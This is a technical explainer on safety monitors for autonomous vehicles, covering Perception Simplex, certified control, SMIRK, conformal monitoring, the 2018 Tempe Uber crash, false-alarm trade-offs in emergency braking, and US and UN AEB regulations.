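The guarantee against collisions covers only stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps off the kerb, even if the lidar detects them immediately.

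Test vehicles already use similar sensing. On the rover built by Nesti and colleagues, the lidar monitor ignores points above the rover's height of half a metre. In the full-size vehicle described in *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025), a learned detector recognises cars, bikes and pedestrians, while a traditional clustering algorithm finds other objects in the lidar data. The developers tuned the clustering by eye on a small set of their own recordings. This may work well, but even an algorithm without machine learning isn't verified until someone has worked out what it can miss with its chosen settings.

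### Using the controller's lane markings

Perception Simplex treats everything in its field of view as if it were in the car's own lane, so it may brake for a car parked beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a successor by several of the same researchers, lets the monitor use lane boundaries that the learned controller has detected. If the controller misses an obstacle in the car's own lane, the monitor brakes. For an obstacle in the next lane, it only releases the accelerator, and it ignores anything further away.

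Safety standards normally forbid a monitor to use unverified information like this. Bansal and colleagues allow it to use a learned output only if a diagram of how faults spread through the software shows no path, in either direction, between that output and the obstacle detection that the monitor checks. Lane detection meets this condition, but a processing step that supplies the obstacle detection doesn't, because a fault there could give wrong information to both the controller and the monitor. Bansal and colleagues prove that the monitor still prevents the collision if only the obstacle detection fails.

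The protection is weaker if lane detection fails as well. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault causes an accident by itself, f₂ the probability that the obstacle fault does so without a monitor, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the monitor. When both faults are present, the probability of an accident is:

- f₁ + f₂ − f₁·f₂ without a monitor,
- f₁ with the original monitor,
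- f₁ + f₂·f₃·(1 − f₁) with the monitor that uses the lane boundaries.

With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.5 and f₃ = 0.4, these are 60%, 20% and 36%. Bansal and colleagues consider this acceptable because a car with wrong lane boundaries is in danger anyway, just as a car with broken brakes is.

That comparison is too favorable, because the condition stops one output from being used to compute the other but lets both depend on the same input. In the simulation, one end-to-end network produces the lane boundaries and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data. An unusual scene could make both wrong at once, and the monitor might then ignore an obstacle that the original version would have braked for.

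### Making the controller prove that the road is clear

According to Jackson and colleagues, a monitor should have three properties. It should be *verifiable*, meaning small enough for a formal proof or exhaustive testing; *tolerant*, meaning that it intervenes only when the controller's action is dangerous; and *sensitive*, meaning that it prevents accidents in a wide range of typical conditions. They argue that a classic monitor, which interprets the sensor data itself, can't have all three.

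Lidar beams reflect off snowflakes, so a simple monitor that brakes for every reflection within the stopping distance stops the car on an empty road when it snows. If the monitor brakes only when at least 10% of the points are that close, it can miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10% of the view. A program that reliably tells snow from motorcycles would solve both problems, but it would probably be too complex to verify.

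This argument is informal and doesn't prove impossibility. Still, Perception Simplex fits it well, because its monitor is verifiable but reacts to harmless objects and loses most of its range in fog. Jackson and colleagues class RSS, the set of rules for safe distances, as tolerant and sensitive but hard to verify, since it relies on the car's full perception system. Ordinary AEB isn't sensitive in their sense because it may brake too late to prevent the collision.

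Their alternative, *certified control*, makes the controller supply evidence that its proposed action is safe. They call this evidence a *certificate*. The monitor only has to check the certificate, which is much easier than producing it, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one. A certificate for continuing straight ahead works as follows:

1. The lidar measures a cloud of points and adds a digital signature, so the controller can select points but can't invent or alter them.
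2. The controller removes the snow. It counts each point's neighbours and discards points that have unusually few.
3. The controller arranges the remaining points in horizontal rows. It sends them to the monitor with the proposed action, the stopping distance and a rectangle that represents the cross-section of the lane ahead.
4. The monitor checks that no point is closer than the stopping distance.
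5. It checks that the rows of points cover the rectangle from side to side and from top to bottom.
6. It checks that the gaps between neighbouring points and rows are below fixed limits.
7. If the certificate passes every check, the car continues. Otherwise, the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

Each point is evidence that a beam travelled that far without hitting anything. Suppose the largest permitted gap is 10 cm, and the controller mistakes a box 50 cm wide and tall for snow. If the controller discards the box's points, it leaves a 50 cm hole, and the monitor rejects the certificate. If it keeps the points, they fail the distance check. Scattered snowflakes leave only small holes, which the monitor accepts. The controller therefore can't hide an obstacle that is both wider and taller than the permitted gaps, however badly its perception works.

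Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model race car. They dropped confetti-like paper in front of it to imitate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate when there was enough free space ahead. They then changed the controller so that it wrongly filtered out thin obstacles, and used plastic cables to represent fallen branches. The missing points left gaps, so the monitor rejected the certificate. These tests show that the monitor can tolerate simulated snow and detect one filtering fault, but they don't measure how often the system would fail on a road.

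The evidence for verifiability is stronger. The monitor has 32 lines of code, while the snow filter and certificate generator, including the libraries they use, have 2,162. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code performs the checks correctly. They also used an automated theorem prover to confirm, for up to 100 lidar points, that a valid certificate rules out any obstacle larger than the gaps. Larger programs take far more work to verify. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines, took 25 to 30 person-years.

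A paper bag and a rock leave the same gap in the certificate's lidar points, so the monitor stops the car for both. A tall, thin pole can fit between the points and go undetected. A bug in the certificate generator stops the car even when the road is clear. The controller and monitor share the same lidar, so a lidar fault can affect both, which is a common-cause failure. Jackson and colleagues suggest a variant in which the monitor has its own sensor and the controller only specifies where that sensor should scan.

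A more serious gap is that the controller supplies the rectangle that marks the lane in the certificate, so it could give perfect evidence that the wrong strip of road is clear. Jackson and colleagues designed and tested separate certificates for lane markings but had not formally verified them.

Certificates also require the controller to justify its decisions, which is difficult for an end-to-end network that turns images directly into driving commands. Developers could add a separate program to produce the certificates. They would not have to verify it, because the monitor checks its output, but it would have to work reliably enough to keep the car moving.

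*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) later applied the idea to trains. A checker that uses classical image processing confirms what an AI system has recognised in a shunting yard. This catches false detections, but it can't confirm an object that the AI never reported, so a formal model of the train's control system acts as a shield against missed objects. The lidar certificate avoids the problem of missed objects because the controller has to prove that the road is empty.

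*Planning to Stop* (2026) also separates proposing a motion from checking it, for robots that must stop at a goal. Its guarantee covers a planned motion of limited length and holds on a real robot only if its controller carries out the motion as certified.

### SMIRK and unfamiliar images

SMIRK is a pedestrian-braking system that uses machine learning in the emergency brake itself. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published SMIRK's code, 185 GB of simulated images and a complete safety case for its learned component (a structured argument, with evidence, that the component is safe enough). SMIRK came out of the same series of Swedish projects as the 2018 review by Borg and colleagues.

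The system decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. A radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision.
2. If this is less than four seconds, a YOLO network with about 7.5 million parameters searches the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of simple rules rejects impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
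5. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes at full force.

The second network, an *autoencoder*, compresses the image by about 97% and then tries to reconstruct it. Because it learned from images of pedestrians, it should reconstruct pedestrians well and other objects badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and doesn't brake for it.

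Borg and colleagues call this guard a safety cage, but it prevents braking when the input is unfamiliar, which is the opposite of what the cages described so far do. They wanted to avoid sudden stops for things like traffic cones, because such stops can be fatal and a driver can't counteract them. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake. The same guard would be much harder to justify in a driverless car, because nobody could brake after a miss.

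SMIRK works only in a simulator, on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight and at up to 70 km/h. There can be no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright and moving slower than 15 km/h. Even with these narrow limits, the safety case required 34 pieces of documentation and evidence.

Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on about 209,000 new images. The limits below are the ones in their results:

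| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences within 80 m with at least two misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the guard, the detector produced too many false detections. The guard reduced them from 330 to 23, but it increased the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 m from 165 to 2,927.

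Most of the additional misses involved a construction worker, the only adult man in these images. The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. Over all distances, the guard increased the misses for the construction worker from 54 to 2,600, but for the adult woman only from 74 to 87. The guard seems to have worked as intended by rejecting someone who looked unfamiliar, but the brake has to work for unfamiliar-looking people too.

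The last row of the table uses a looser limit than SMIRK's written requirement. The requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-image sequences, while the test results use a limit of 3%. With the guard, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the written requirement.

Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. SMIRK braked in all of them and prevented 23 collisions. In one of the remaining two, it reduced the speed from 11 m/s to 3.1 m/s. In the second, a pedestrian 20 m away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit the pedestrian at almost its original speed. According to the stopping-distance formula, the car could not have stopped in time, but prompt braking at 8 m/s² should have roughly halved its speed, so the brakes seem to have taken effect much later. SMIRK did not brake in any of the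 13 scenarios with non-pedestrian objects.

Those objects were simple shapes such as cubes and cones, so the results are weak evidence of how the guard would handle a deer or a person in a wheelchair. The guard also couldn't reliably distinguish cylinders from pedestrians at close range, so the developers switched it off for objects less than 10 m away. Once the guard has rejected an object, SMIRK continues to treat it as unfamiliar, whatever later images show. This could be dangerous outside the simulator, because a single error could keep SMIRK from braking for a pedestrian during the whole approach.

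### Statistical limits on missed hazards

The autoencoder's threshold does not guarantee how many pedestrians it will reject. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to build a monitor from a vision-language model, a type of AI that can answer questions about images. The model receives a camera image with the planned path drawn on it and estimates whether the car will collide if it follows that path.

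Suppose the developers have 99 recorded plans that led to collisions, each with a danger score from the model. They want to miss at most 10% of dangerous plans, so they set the threshold at the 90th-highest score. If a new dangerous plan comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of reaching the threshold.

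The calculation works even if the model is bad at its task, but the threshold is then so low that the monitor rejects nearly every plan. To avoid this, Marques and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vision-language model's internal values instead of using its answers. They also gave more weight to recorded scenes that resembled the current one.

The monitor was tested in a driving simulator with two models, Qwen and Cosmos. The target was to miss at most 10% of hazards. A plan counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision.

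| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged | Safe plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own answers | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Cosmos's own answers | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Conformal monitor with Qwen | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Conformal monitor with Cosmos | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The Qwen version greatly improves detection but also raises many false alarms. It correctly flagged about 2,230 of 2,489 unsafe plans and wrongly rejected about 6,650 of 12,832 safe ones. That is about three false alarms for every correct one, so a car that braked at each alarm would make little progress.

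The guarantee assumes that the recorded and new examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. Independent examples from the same source meet this condition, but images from a video don't. Marques and colleagues had 40,455 images from only 90 simulated drives, or about 450 per drive. Hundreds of images of one wall contain much less information than the same number of images of different walls. They also tested the monitor on scenarios that weren't used in calibration, which makes the test more realistic but means that the recorded and new examples don't come from quite the same source.

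Marques and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The measured rates are statistically compatible with the 90% target, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't apply under these conditions.

Even when the limit holds, it applies only to the average miss rate. A monitor could detect every wall, miss half of the pedestrians and still miss fewer than 10% of obstacles overall. Developers can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each kind of obstacle, but they need enough recorded accidents of each kind. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the limit for every individual scene from finite data.

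A stricter limit on missed hazards requires more recorded accidents. To miss at most one hazard in a thousand, conformal prediction needs at least 999 dangerous examples to set the threshold. Marques and colleagues used 856 for the final correction, so under this limit the threshold would be infinite and the monitor would reject every plan.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certificates for AI systems, has a related difficulty. Each certificate covers a declared range of conditions, so a runtime monitor has to trigger a fallback when conditions leave that range, for example in extreme weather. The guarantee therefore depends on another detector of unfamiliar conditions. The paper uses a general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, to calculate how many samples a certificate needs. For a failure rate of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the usual form of this inequality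 requires about 2.3 billion billion samples. The formula for failure-free runs requires 4.6 billion, still far more than anyone could collect on a test track.

### When the unverified part moves into the monitor

| Approach | Independence from the learned controller | Verifiability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | Separate algorithm, and a separate sensor if the designers add one | Proof of which objects it detects | Stationary solid objects above a minimum size, in clear air |
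| Synergistic Simplex | Uses the controller's lane boundaries | The same proof, if the lane boundaries are right | The same objects, with fewer reactions to neighbouring lanes |
| Certified control | The controller selects the evidence from a shared sensor | Proof of a 32-line checker | Obstacles larger than the permitted gaps, even in moderate snow |
| SMIRK | Its own networks, but possibly sensors shared with other functions | Tests on simulated images | Upright pedestrians in one simulated setting |
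| Conformal monitor | A separate model, calibrated on one planner's driving | A statistical limit, if the data are exchangeable | Any collision that the model can foresee from the image |

The methods that can detect the widest range of hazards have the weakest guarantees. A vision-language model might predict that a child is about to run into the road, which lidar geometry can't do, but nobody can prove in which cases the model will succeed.

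*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes an extreme case of a learned monitor, in which a factory robot's safety monitor is itself a neural network that processes lidar data. The developers trained it on simulated scenes and 7 minutes 23 seconds of real recordings. The monitor has clearly defined stop zones, which an engineer could measure. But correct dimensions don't help if the network fails to detect an arm inside a zone, so an assessor would have to verify the network's detection as well as the stop rule, and detection is harder to verify.

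A learned monitor can still reduce risk. The calculation for dividing safety duties required only a measured failure rate of one in a thousand, not a proof, and testers can measure a network's failure rate too. But the monitor and the controller may fail together. If both learned from similar camera images, both may miss a pedestrian in unusual clothes.

The most important property of a monitor is whether an error in the learned part can prevent the car from braking. It can in SMIRK, where the car brakes only if both networks agree. A wrong lane boundary can also prevent braking in Synergistic Simplex. Designers can avoid this by letting a verified lidar check brake on its own and using the learned detector only to trigger additional braking. The learned detector could then brake for the child at the kerb, and its mistakes could never stop the lidar check from braking for a lorry, though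 they could make the car brake unnecessarily.

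## False alarms and the authority to brake

A lidar check that can't tell a paper bag from a rock will sometimes stop the car unnecessarily, and so will a learned detector that can trigger the brakes. Needless stops annoy passengers and endanger the traffic behind. Drivers respond by switching the monitor off, and manufacturers by making it brake later, more gently or in fewer situations, any of which can reduce its coverage.

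### Why most activations can be false

As an illustration, suppose a car gets into a true emergency once every 200,000 km, and its monitor detects every one but also brakes needlessly once every 20,000 km. Over 200,000 km, the monitor brakes eleven times, and ten of those are false alarms.

This monitor is very accurate. If it checks the road ten times a second at an average speed of 50 km/h, it makes 14.4 million checks in 20,000 km and gets one wrong. False activations still outnumber true ones because emergencies are so rare.

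Someone who drives 15,000 km a year would experience a false activation about every 16 months and a true emergency about every 13 years. The driver may therefore experience about ten false activations, each a reason to switch the brake off, before it prevents a collision. A company with 1,000 driverless cars, each covering 300 km a day, would record 15 needless stops and one or two real emergencies daily. Passengers complain about needless stops, while a prevented collision leaves little trace, so its engineers would probably hear far more about the false alarms.

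The ratio alone doesn't show that a monitor is too sensitive. Let P be the probability that an emergency is real, H the harm that braking prevents if it is, and F the harm that braking causes if it isn't. Braking reduces the expected harm if

P·H > (1 − P)·F.

With P = 1/11, this holds as long as H is more than ten times F. If needless stops cause only minor harm, such as spilled coffee, the monitor's settings should stay as they are. The monitor's benefit would disappear if one needless stop in ten caused a crash as severe as those it prevents.

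### Needless braking and the car behind

Suppose a car at 100 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there. The driver behind is following one second, or 28 m, back and takes 1.5 seconds to react. By then the gap has shrunk to 19 m and the front car is 43 km/h slower than the car behind. Even if the driver behind now brakes just as hard, the difference in speed remains, and the cars collide about 1.6 seconds later.

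Weaker or shorter braking is much less dangerous. At 2.5 m/s², the gap is still 25 m when the second driver reacts, and the difference in speed is less than 14 km/h. Full braking that ends after half a second has a similarly small effect.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated needless braking in several car models. In February 2022 it opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking with driver assistance switched on. It knew of no resulting crashes at that point. In the same month it began investigating 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints about their emergency brakes, including six reports of collisions with minor injuries. NHTSA widened the Honda investigation to about three million cars in April 2024.

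These numbers don't measure how often the brakes activate falsely. The Honda figures amount to roughly one complaint per 6,000 cars, but many drivers probably never report a single needless stop, and some may complain about braking that was justified.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings.

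Uber's software combined data from a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and used the classification and the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It treated objects in the "other" category as stationary. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and their operators had routinely encountered such pedestrians.

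The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian:

| Time before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the lane to the left |
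| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors first detected the pedestrian from about 107 m away, more than three times the distance the car needed to stop, but the software failed to predict that she would keep walking. Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, it would have needed about 27 m to stop, and it was about 28 m from the point of impact when the software placed her partly in its lane. A monitor that braked for any object in the lane, without classifying it or predicting its path, could have stopped the car just in time.

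Instead, the software planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds before impact this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³, to prevent a collision. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. The operator could take over during this second, but received no alert that it had begun. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

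When the second was over, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Full braking from the moment the software registered the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to about 31 km/h, again assuming a delay of 0.3 seconds. Removing only the one-second delay would have achieved much less. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds left. Braking immediately within that limit would have reduced its speed by about 13 km/h.

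The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. The NTSB also cites research on automation complacency showing that people get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer. The human backup may therefore become less reliable as the controller improves.

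### Volvo's disabled brake

The XC90 came from the factory with its own emergency brake, City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies, so each might misinterpret the other's signals. And the brake module had no rule for which braking command to follow if both systems sent one.

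Both reasons came from an unsolved integration problem, not from the concern about false alarms that had led Uber to delay braking in its own software.

Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety switched on, varying the woman's walking speed and direction across 20 runs. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 runs the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

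The brake's manufacturer ran these simulations and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 69 km/h, the highest speed at which City Safety could respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same car model and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The factory brake would therefore probably have at least made the crash less severe.

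Uber resumed testing nine months later. It had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system had priority in which circumstances, so City Safety could stay on. It had also removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the severity of a collision, and raised the limit on how fast deceleration could change from 5 to 20 m/s³. The company reported no increase in false alarms, though it had lowered its maximum testing speed from 72 to 40 km/h.

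### Who may override whom

In the Tempe car, turning on the automated driving system disabled the monitor. In a safety bag, by contrast, the controller must not be able to disable the monitor or weaken its braking.

When the controller and the monitor issue different brake commands, designers can have the vehicle apply the stronger one. The controller can then increase braking above the level set by the monitor but cannot reduce it below that level.

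A controller with a veto over the monitor could cancel many false alarms, but it could also cancel necessary braking. The controller often has more information than the monitor and might recognise a paper bag that the lidar check treats as a solid obstacle. The monitor, however, exists for situations in which the controller is wrong. At 1.4 seconds before impact, when City Safety would have braked in Volvo's simulation, Uber's software was still planning to steer around the woman and had not detected an emergency. With a veto, it could have cancelled the braking because of this error.

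A human driver has a better claim to override the monitor, since an attentive person may notice that the obstacle is harmless. But the monitor should brake unless the driver deliberately overrides it, without first waiting for the driver to act. Uber's software waited a full second for an operator it had not alerted.

The US Department of Transportation has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Without a pedal, passengers could not brake in the usual way if both the controller and the monitor missed a hazard.

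### What production AEB achieves

Crash statistics show that ordinary emergency brakes are useful despite their false alarms. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, estimates that cars with automatic emergency braking have 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes and that pedestrian detection reduces pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) cites both estimates.

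PARTS, a partnership in which car makers and NHTSA share data, published a larger and more recent analysis in January 2025. It found that AEB had reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. It also found that pedestrian detection had reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%. Darkness may explain part of this. The institute's study found no benefit on unlit roads at night, and according to NHTSA, 77% of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark.

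Both front-to-rear estimates count crashes in which the equipped car runs into another vehicle. They omit crashes in which the equipped car brakes needlessly and is hit from behind, so they slightly overstate the net benefit if such crashes are common.

A 50% reduction is a great success for a safety feature in cars that people drive, but far too little for a safety bag. Suppose a monitor around a learned controller had a coverage of 50%. To stay below one accident per hundred million hours, the controller could create at most one hazard in 50 million hours. In the earlier example, the controller could create one in 100,000 hours, because the monitor failed only once in a thousand hazards.

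The comparison is rough because human drivers and networks create different hazards, and because a brake that halves the impact speed still counts as a failure in these statistics. Manufacturers have also designed production AEB to leave the driver in charge and to avoid false alarms, so a monitor for a driverless car could brake earlier. Still, nobody should assume that an ordinary AEB system would give a self-driving car 99.9% coverage.

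### The US rule and its proposed delay

About 90% of new light vehicles in the United States already had some form of AEB in 2022, mostly because manufacturers had promised to install it. The promise covered only low speeds, while most deaths and injuries occur in crashes above 40 km/h. In May 2024, NHTSA therefore issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires much better performance. NHTSA estimated that each year the standard would save at least 362 lives, prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries, and cost $354 million. It expected most cars to need only new software.

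The current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires the brake to work between 10 and 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for pedestrians. In the vehicle tests, the car must avoid any contact:

| Vehicle ahead | Test speed, automatic braking only | Test speed, driver also brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
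| Moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Braking at 0.3 to 0.5 g from the same speed, 12–40 m ahead | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

In tests where the driver also brakes, the pedal input begins one second after the warning. The car must also avoid a pedestrian dummy in daylight and in darkness. All tests take place on a dry, even surface with excellent grip, without rain or fog, so a pass doesn't show that the car can stop on a wet road.

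The 80 km/h test makes the conflict with false alarms worse. At that speed, a car has to start braking about 14 m before the last point at which a driver could still steer around the obstacle, as the brake-or-steer calculation showed. A brake that passes the test will therefore sometimes activate when the driver is about to change lanes.

To limit needless braking, the standard includes two false-activation tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate that reflects radar strongly, like those road workers use to cover trenches. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. In both tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. This limit is sensible because the driver behind can usually cope with braking of that force. But two staged tests can't measure how often a system brakes falsely in traffic. The system in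 the illustrative example could pass both and still brake needlessly once every 20,000 km. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than that, testers would need about 60,000 km of representative driving without a false activation.

The standard bars manufacturers from providing an off switch, except for police vehicles, towing and low-range four-wheel drive. It also lets them allow deactivation when another vehicle system would have a "negative ancillary impact" on AEB. Read literally, this exception could cover an automated driving system whose radars interfere with AEB, as Uber's did. To prevent another crash like the one in Tempe, a regulator would have to narrow the exception for self-driving cars.

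In November 2024, NHTSA clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in a pedestrian test, but denied other requests for changes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents car makers, then asked a federal appeals court to review the rule.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the compliance date of its automatic emergency braking rule for large manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that the technology has progressed less than expected. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. The public has 60 days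 from the proposal's official publication to comment. The 2029 date remains in force until NHTSA adopts the proposal.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because manufacturers already had more than five years to comply and 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the deployment of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking. It opposes any weakening of the requirements.

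The 90% figure is a weak argument, because a brake that works at 40 km/h may fail the test at 80. The point about self-driving cars is stronger, because if emergency brakes still have trouble at high speed and in the dark, developers can't rely on them to contain an unverified controller in those conditions. By NHTSA's 2024 estimate, the rule would save 724 lives over two years of full effect. The delay would lead to fewer additional deaths than that, since some manufacturers will meet the standard early, but NHTSA has yet to show that the false activations the delay would prevent are dangerous enough to justify those deaths.

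### The UN and EU rules

The European Union has required AEB for vehicles ahead on all new cars since July 2024, and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. The technical requirements are in UN Regulation No. 152. Unlike the US standard, it permits an off switch, but the switch must require at least two deliberate actions and must not work above 10 km/h. AEB turns back on the next time the driver starts the car.

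The driver must also be able to interrupt a warning or an automatic stop. Under the regulation, the driver can do this with any positive action that shows awareness of the emergency, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or using the indicator.

This makes sense for a human driver, but it creates a risk when developers build a self-driving car on such a vehicle, because a learned controller also accelerates and uses the indicator. If the brake is designed to treat these commands as signs of an attentive driver, a controller that has missed an obstacle can cancel the emergency stop by signalling a lane change. Developers therefore have to make sure that only a human can trigger the override.

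### Warning, partial braking and late triggering

Designers can reduce false alarms by having the system wait longer before braking. Many apparent emergencies resolve themselves as the car gets closer, because the pedestrian stops or the car ahead turns off. As the system waits, the probability P that the emergency is real rises, but the harm H that braking can still prevent falls. At 80 km/h, a car with a braking delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s² needs about 37 m to stop. If it triggers the brakes 30 m from a stationary obstacle, a third of a second too late, it hits the obstacle at about 40 km/h.

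Extra checks also mean the car travels farther before it brakes. At 72 km/h, it travels 2 m in the tenth of a second spent confirming an object, and Uber's car travelled almost 20 m during its one-second delay.

A false warning does much less harm than unnecessary braking, so production systems usually warn the driver first. UN Regulation No. 152 generally requires the warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking. An attentive driver can then brake or steer, and a false warning doesn't endanger the car behind. However, drivers who get too many false warnings learn to ignore the true ones.

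Partial braking gives the monitor more time to decide whether to brake fully. Suppose the car is travelling at 80 km/h and starts braking gently, at 3 m/s², when it is 50 m from the apparent obstacle. After the brake delay and one second of gentle braking, it is about 23 m away and travelling at 69 km/h. It can still stop if full force is available at once, so the monitor can postpone the decision to brake fully from 37 m to 23 m. If the obstacle turns out to be a paper bag, the car has slowed by 11 km/h and the driver behind has had time to react. The drawback is that the monitor intervenes 13 m earlier than it otherwise would, so it will brake gently more often.

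A warning is no use to a driverless car, but the car can brake partially and drive more slowly. At 72 km/h, with the same delay and deceleration, the monitor has to brake about 1.6 seconds before a collision. At 40 km/h it can wait until one second before, when even an attentive driver would have almost no time left to steer around the obstacle. At the lower speed, the monitor therefore has to predict less far ahead and interrupts fewer manoeuvres that would have succeeded. This may be why Uber could remove its one-second delay after the crash without reporting more false alarms.

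## How protection changes as the controller learns

Developers can measure how many hazards a monitor stops, but they measure it with a particular version of the controller. Car makers train new versions on data from their fleets, so next year's controller will make different mistakes. If the share of hazards the monitor stops changes with each version, one measurement can't support a safety claim for all of them.

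### The multiplication argument

The case for splitting safety duties relied on a shortcut, in which testers measure two factors separately and multiply them:

accident rate = controller's hazard rate × (1 − coverage).

Suppose the limit is one accident per hundred million kilometres. To show this directly at 95% confidence, testers would need to run a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 300 km a day, for 1,000 days without an accident. If the monitor stops 99% of hazards, the controller may create one hazard per million kilometres, which testers can show with ten days of hazard-free driving by the same fleet. They also have to show that the monitor reaches 99%, which requires it to stop about 300 hazards in a row. After an update to the controller, they would repeat only the ten days of driving, because the monitor has not changed.

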